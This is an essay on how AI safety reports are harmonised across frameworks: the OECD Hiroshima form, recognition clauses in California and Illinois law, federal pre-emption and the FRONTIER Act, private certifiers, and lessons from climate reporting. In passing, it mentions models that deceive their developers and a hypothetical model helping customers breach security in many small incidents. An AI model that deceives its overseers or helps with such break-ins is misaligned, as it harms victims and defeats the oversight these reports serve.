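Tick boxes save companies time, but they can hide differences that a written answer would reveal. The new question on how a company identifies risks lists 17 practices, plus "other". A company that hired outside testers once, two years ago, can tick the same box as one that hires them for every model. The form has no space beside the box to say how often the company uses testers, on which models or with what result.

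The OECD also dropped the open question about how a company tests its models before release. In the first round, in 2025, the answers to that question included some of the most checkable statements, such as OpenAI's account of its outside testers. OpenAI could still give this information in the comments at the end of the section, or in the "Verify and validate" row of a table about the stages of an AI system's life. But a company can now leave out these details without evading a question.

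In other places the new questions are clearly better. The OECD has replaced the yes-or-no question about incident reports with an open one about how the company uses those reports to update its risk assessments and correct problems. Another new question covers who decides whether to deploy a model, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. Google didn't explain in its first report what test results would stop a launch, and that would be harder to leave out under the new question.

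Saeri and colleagues identified a more basic problem in version 2.0, which is that a company could describe its entire risk management process without naming a single risk it faces or stating which of its measures addresses which risk. Judging by the form, this is largely true for the most severe risks. Under the question on thresholds, a company "may also describe" contexts in which its models could pose intolerable risk, but it doesn't have to. Biological weapons appear only as an example in brackets, beside a general box for companies that have thresholds.

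The criticism is a little too strong for everyday risks. The boxes on copyright, for instance, are under a heading about outputs that may infringe it, so a company that ticks "filtering results" has linked a measure to a risk. The same is roughly true of privacy and cybersecurity. The OECD could easily extend this to severe risks by adding a table with one column for the risks a company considers serious and another for what it does about each. Companies that write EU model reports already have to work this out, so they could mostly copy from those reports, removing some passages for security.

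Reporting outside the Hiroshima form has the same problem. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly reported at least one measure against AI risks, but rarely connected it to a specific risk. To fix this, they suggest reporting against an existing catalogue of controls. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must list every control in the standard and justify including or excluding it, so it can't omit one without explanation. NIST's framework has 72 subcategories that could serve the same purpose. However, going through all 72 would be about as much work as completing the whole Hiroshima form, which might deter the small firms the OECD most wants to attract.

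The right balance between tick boxes and written answers probably depends on the company. A small firm that uses a chatbot for customer service can reasonably just tick boxes, because few people need more than that. But the details are the main reason to read a report from a company that trains frontier models. Both would be better served by a form with a core of tick boxes for everyone and written questions on tests and thresholds for model developers only. On the current form, they answer nearly the same questions.

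### One record, several reports

The most ambitious remedy would replace separate reports with a database in which a company records each fact once. Software would then use it to fill in every framework's form.

Suppose a company tests whether a model helps novices plan the production of a pathogen. The entry would hold the model's version, the date, the number of participants, the participants' scores with and without the model, the evaluator's name and whether the safeguards were on. Each item would have a label showing who may see it. From this one entry, the software could tick the Hiroshima box for published test results and add the link. It could draft the summary that California requires, and put the scores, the method and the sample outputs into the EU model report. When the company repeats the test, it updates the entry, and the software flags every document that still has the old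 result.

That last step would reduce the work of keeping several published descriptions of the same practice consistent, which the other remedies barely affect. Listed companies already do something similar with their accounts. In the US they must attach a standard tag to each figure, so investors' software can compare revenue across thousands of companies.

AI reporting is not ready for this, mainly because "successful attack", unlike revenue, has no standard definition. People would first have to agree on the tags, which is the same work as building the glossary and the common core. Regulators also want a good deal of judgement. A database can record that 40 of 500 attempts succeeded, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sign the decision. Software also can't do much to shorten the approval process.

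Mistakes would also spread further, because a wrong date would appear in every report. Mislabelling confidential information could be worse. The OECD tells companies to leave such information out of their submissions, while the AI Office needs the full details of dangerous tests, so one wrong label could put details meant for a regulator on a public website.

The 2026 Hiroshima form is a small step in this direction. Ema and colleagues had complained that the OECD published the first reports as PDF files, which made them hard to search or compare. Software can at least count the new form's tick-box answers. Most questions also have a field where companies can name tools and metrics from a shared OECD catalogue, so two companies that use the same test can refer to it by the same name. But a company still has to submit everything through the OECD's online form, whatever system it uses for its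 own records.

A shared record would also make the "delta reporting" that Ema and colleagues wanted almost automatic, because software could compare this year's entries with last year's and list every difference. The list would include changes that weaken a promise, which Zhu found companies often omit from their own accounts. Readers would probably value this more than anything else in the record, but some companies would see it as a good reason to keep the record private.

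## Mutual recognition, one legal standard, or several frameworks side by side

A company can keep one excellent record of its practices and still have to file several reports, because only the body responsible for a framework can decide to accept a report written for another. Governments could change this through mutual recognition or by passing a single law that replaces several sets of rules. They could also keep the separate frameworks and accept some duplication.

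### When one authority accepts another's rules

The most developed recognition clauses are in the American state laws, and they recognise only federal rules. Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical safety incidents. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then tell the office that it intends to follow the federal standard instead. As long as it follows that standard, it satisfies California's section on incident reporting, even if California never receives a report.

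California can still penalise the developer, because failing to meet the federal standard then violates SB 53. Illinois has a similar clause, and McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* points out that the state's attorney general could use it to enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce. California must also withdraw its recognition if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, so a later administration couldn't weaken the standard below them and keep that recognition.

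California can designate guidance documents, so a voluntary framework could acquire legal force this way. For example, if CAISI published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents within ten days and California designated it, a developer that had told California it would rely on the guidance would break state law by reporting on day 11, even though following the guidance had been optional. California seems to have nothing to designate yet. The clause would also exempt the developer only from incident reporting, so it would still have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model.

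Illinois offers to recognise more but sets stricter conditions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a federal regime must match or exceed the state's rules on incident reporting, catastrophic risk reduction and independent audits. A federal rule that covered only incidents could therefore replace a developer's reports to California but not its reports to Illinois. This condition protects the Illinois audits, but it means developers file more reports.

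Without such conditions, recognition tends to make the weaker standard the effective one, because companies can choose the least demanding rules. Testing for equivalence is difficult, though, because one set of rules is rarely stricter in every respect. The EU code is stricter about stolen weights, for example, while California's law may be stricter about models that deceive their developers. If the AI Office accepted California's reports in place of its own, it might not hear about a theft that injured nobody, and California might not hear about some deceptions if it accepted the EU's reports.

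*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the two regimes by Gomez and colleagues, which found that they differ in their categories of harm. Regulators could still accept each other's reports on incidents that both regimes cover and request a separate report on the rest. This would be less elegant than full recognition, but no information would be lost.

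Neither the EU nor the G7 appears to have offered to accept reports written for the other, and the OECD says explicitly that a Hiroshima report is not equivalent to compliance elsewhere. Business at OECD called for rules that work together across borders, but it did not ask regulators to accept one another's reports.

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the one that became law, would go further. It would treat a developer with a similar safety protocol as compliant if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. A signatory of the EU code's safety chapter could presumably qualify with little extra writing. But Illinois would credit the developer for agreeing to the EU's requirements, and only the AI Office would be able to check whether the developer met them.

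California also has a slower way to bring its rules closer to others. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider international standards and adopt federal definitions where they are consistent with the law's purposes. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendations. If several governments reviewed their definitions this way, they would have fewer differences to reconcile.

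### One law in place of several

A single national law would avoid the problem of equivalence, because companies could not choose to follow another state's rules. It would probably also end the 2023 White House commitments, which companies agreed to follow only until regulation replaced them.

The Trump administration presents pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, as a way to remove obstacles to American companies competing with China. Its legislative framework of March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, makes a similar case. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband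 Breakfast, 2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore shows very little about the cost of writing similar safety reports for several states.

The case for a single law is weaker for frontier safety than for AI regulation in general. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three have already effectively created a national compliance standard. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned that inconsistent rules could be especially expensive for small businesses, but his example was a conflict between age-verification and privacy rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).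 Small businesses rarely train frontier models, and the heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to large developers.

The White House's response to a Utah bill suggests that it objects to more than inconsistency between state laws. The bill used California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and its 15-day deadline for incident reports, but added a child protection plan for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. In February 2026 the White House called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and it failed in the state Senate. If the White House had mainly wanted consistent state laws, it could have asked Utah to drop the additions.

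CSIS argues that Congress should use the state laws as a blueprint, because legislators have already learned which duties companies will accept and the laws serve goals in the administration's own AI Action Plan, such as evaluating national security risks. Anthropic offered another starting point in 2025, a transparency proposal for legislators to use at state, federal or international level. If several legislatures adopted the same text, they would have little need to recognise each other's rules. However, Anthropic would be subject to the resulting law, and CSIS found it surprising that the draft left out security measures.

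A blueprint based on laws that have passed also leaves out what legislators had to give up to pass them. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards California's final text once it became the benchmark. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to hold back models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that duty. If Congress copied the text that passed and barred states from going further, it would make a political compromise the strictest standard allowed nationwide.

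The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is stronger than that. Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the June draft, introduced the bill in July 2026. The table compares the state laws with the bill as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

| | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, over three years |
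| Contents of the safety framework | Required topics, but the company decides how strict to be | Minimum requirements set by a Commerce Department official |
| Outside audit of compliance | Illinois only, from 2028 | Every year |
| Outside judgement on whether risk is acceptable | None | Licensed private verifiers, for the very largest developers |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Not reportable in California or Illinois | Reportable |
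| Power to suspend a model | None | Commerce secretary, for 45 days at first, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying a suspension |

A start-up that had spent $2 billion on its models but earned only $100 million would escape the heavier state duties but fall under the federal ones. The bill would therefore add more duties for developers than it removed. In exchange, its ninth section would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, although a lawyer could argue that obligations already in force aren't new.

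The fear that pre-emption would remove duties without replacing them applies better to other federal attempts, such as the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. By then, Colorado had replaced its act with a lighter one, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the group saying the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

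Even the FRONTIER Act could leave a temporary gap between state and federal rules. Officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and overrode state rules at once, those requirements would not be due until 28 August, and federal agencies often miss such deadlines. Congress could prevent the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

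Freezing state law also carries a longer-term risk. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze in an earlier House draft. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter and wrote the bill that the White House opposed, said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Trahan's rewrite of the bill, outlined on 19 November, would leave stricter state laws in force, which is known as floor pre-emption. This answers most of the states' objection but gives up much of what the industry wanted, since a developer could still face federal rules and several stricter state ones. It would also again require a test of equivalence. If the federal law covered every theft of weights but allowed ten days to report it, and Illinois covered fewer thefts but allowed only 72 hours, someone would have to decide which law was more protective.

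As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and no action since the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Trahan has not released the full text of the new version. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build new models. Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, but Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require, and more to override a veto. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

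### Leaving the frameworks side by side

The best argument for several frameworks is that nobody knew in advance which requirements would work. The moratorium vote came before California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier safety laws. If the Senate had backed the moratorium, there would probably be no Illinois audits to learn from in 2028 and much less for Congress to copy. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers also resemble a model that Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted.

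Separate frameworks also let each authority request the information its own readers can use. With a single document, developers would have to either omit the confidential details of weapons-related tests or withhold the document from the public.

Having several frameworks is also supposed to protect against one bad standard, but it can do so only if their faults differ. According to Schwab and colleagues, a comparison by Gomez and colleagues found some of the same gaps in California's law and the EU's AI Act. Neither requires companies to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Suppose a model helps 30 customers, one at a time, get past different companies' security, and no single break-in meets the reporting threshold. The developer could comply with both sets of rules without telling either authority about the pattern. Many of the same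 people helped draft the frameworks, so the number of frameworks probably overstates how much protection they give.

Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how differently governments have acted. In August 2026 they examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Canada. They looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting certain conduct, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models.

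The authors argue that countries can close gaps in their own rules before they reach an international agreement on which AI capabilities to prohibit. This supports acting separately, but not the claim that differences are good in themselves. Their results also weaken the case for separate frameworks as a way to experiment, since a government that issues non-binding guidance in familiar words isn't testing much. The same results mean that developers have to obey far fewer frameworks than exist around the world.

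Companies can follow different rules in different markets more easily in AI than in some other fields. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that the EU's data protection law spread abroad because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply, and keeping a second, weaker system made no economic sense. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. But Iradukunda, whom they also cite, argues that the EU code will become a global baseline for its signatories because its safety measures apply to the model itself.

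Both could be right, because a customer in Kenya may benefit from a safeguard that a developer built into its model for the EU but be unable to read the report on whether it works. Leaving the frameworks side by side may therefore limit what readers learn more than it reduces the safety of the models.

### Private certifiers

Standards could also compete within one country. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use. Those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (private suits for damages) over customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, for example, the victim generally couldn't sue the developer for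 damages.

Certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so a better test could spread without waiting for a legislature. They could also pass safety information between developers that might breach antitrust law if they shared it directly. Unlike a signature on a pledge, a certificate would have clear financial value to the company, which might encourage it to provide more detail.

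Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict certifier costs a developer $20 million in fees and delays and a lenient one costs $5 million. Both certificates bring the same legal protection, so the developer saves $15 million by choosing the lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the certifiers. But officials could then need to apply the same equivalence test to the certifiers' standards.

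Illinois tries to protect its auditors' independence by barring financial interests between auditor and developer and by forbidding fees that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers and have Congress's auditors report each year on how independent the verifiers are of the industry. It would also make verification compulsory for the largest developers, so they could not avoid it by giving up legal protection.

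Private certification would not necessarily make companies easier to compare. If two developers held certificates from bodies that used different tests, a reader would know only that each had passed its own certifier's tests. Schruers argued at the December debate that lawmakers should define what an AI audit measures before requiring one, and suggested drawing on international standards bodies. A few shared measurements would help readers, even if certifiers could add their own.

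### What climate reporting suggests

Climate reporting also began with inconsistent formats and vocabularies. Researchers and other intermediaries collected companies' reports and identified the gaps. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) issued a common set of voluntary recommendations, which informed international sustainability standards in 2023. Saeri and colleagues see AI reporting as being at the start of the same process, with the Hiroshima framework as an early attempt to standardise what companies disclose.

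The most encouraging result is the relative cut of about 8% in British companies' emissions after the UK made reporting mandatory. The UK introduced that rule in 2013, four years before the task force's recommendations, so the cut can't be evidence that an international standard has to come first. It better supports introducing a national mandate while other countries still have different rules. The EU also wrote its own standards alongside the international ones, so climate reporting did not end in one rulebook. For AI, this is an argument against delaying legal duties until harmonisation is complete, and against expecting harmonisation alone to change companies' behaviour.

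Collecting reports and comparing them publicly carries over well to AI safety, as does using a common core with different requirements for each sector, which sustainability standards already have. The measurement carries over badly because AI safety has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same everywhere. A company that burns less fuel emits less, but if regulators published each AI developer's number of incidents, a developer could lower its number either by improving its safeguards or by looking less carefully for them. A catastrophe may also be unlikely in any one year, so several years without an incident would reveal little about how much risk a company was taking.

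AI models also change much faster than factories. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, if a developer's agent can complete a one-hour task when the developer files a yearly report, its successor will be able to complete a task of more than three hours by the next report. Over the six years between the climate task force's recommendations and the international standards, task length would increase more than a thousandfold. A test that separates dangerous models from safe ones when negotiations begin could be useless by the time countries adopt it.

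The parts of an agreement that are slow to change should therefore cover matters that go out of date slowly, such as who receives a report, what counts as an incident and who may see confidential details. Ball argues for regulating companies rather than individual models, partly because developers update models almost weekly. Company-level rules would suit questions such as who can stop a release or how staff raise concerns, which a company can answer once a year. Test results need a different schedule. California and the EU already tie model reports to releases, and an international standard could do the same while leaving the choice of tests to a body that can change them within weeks.
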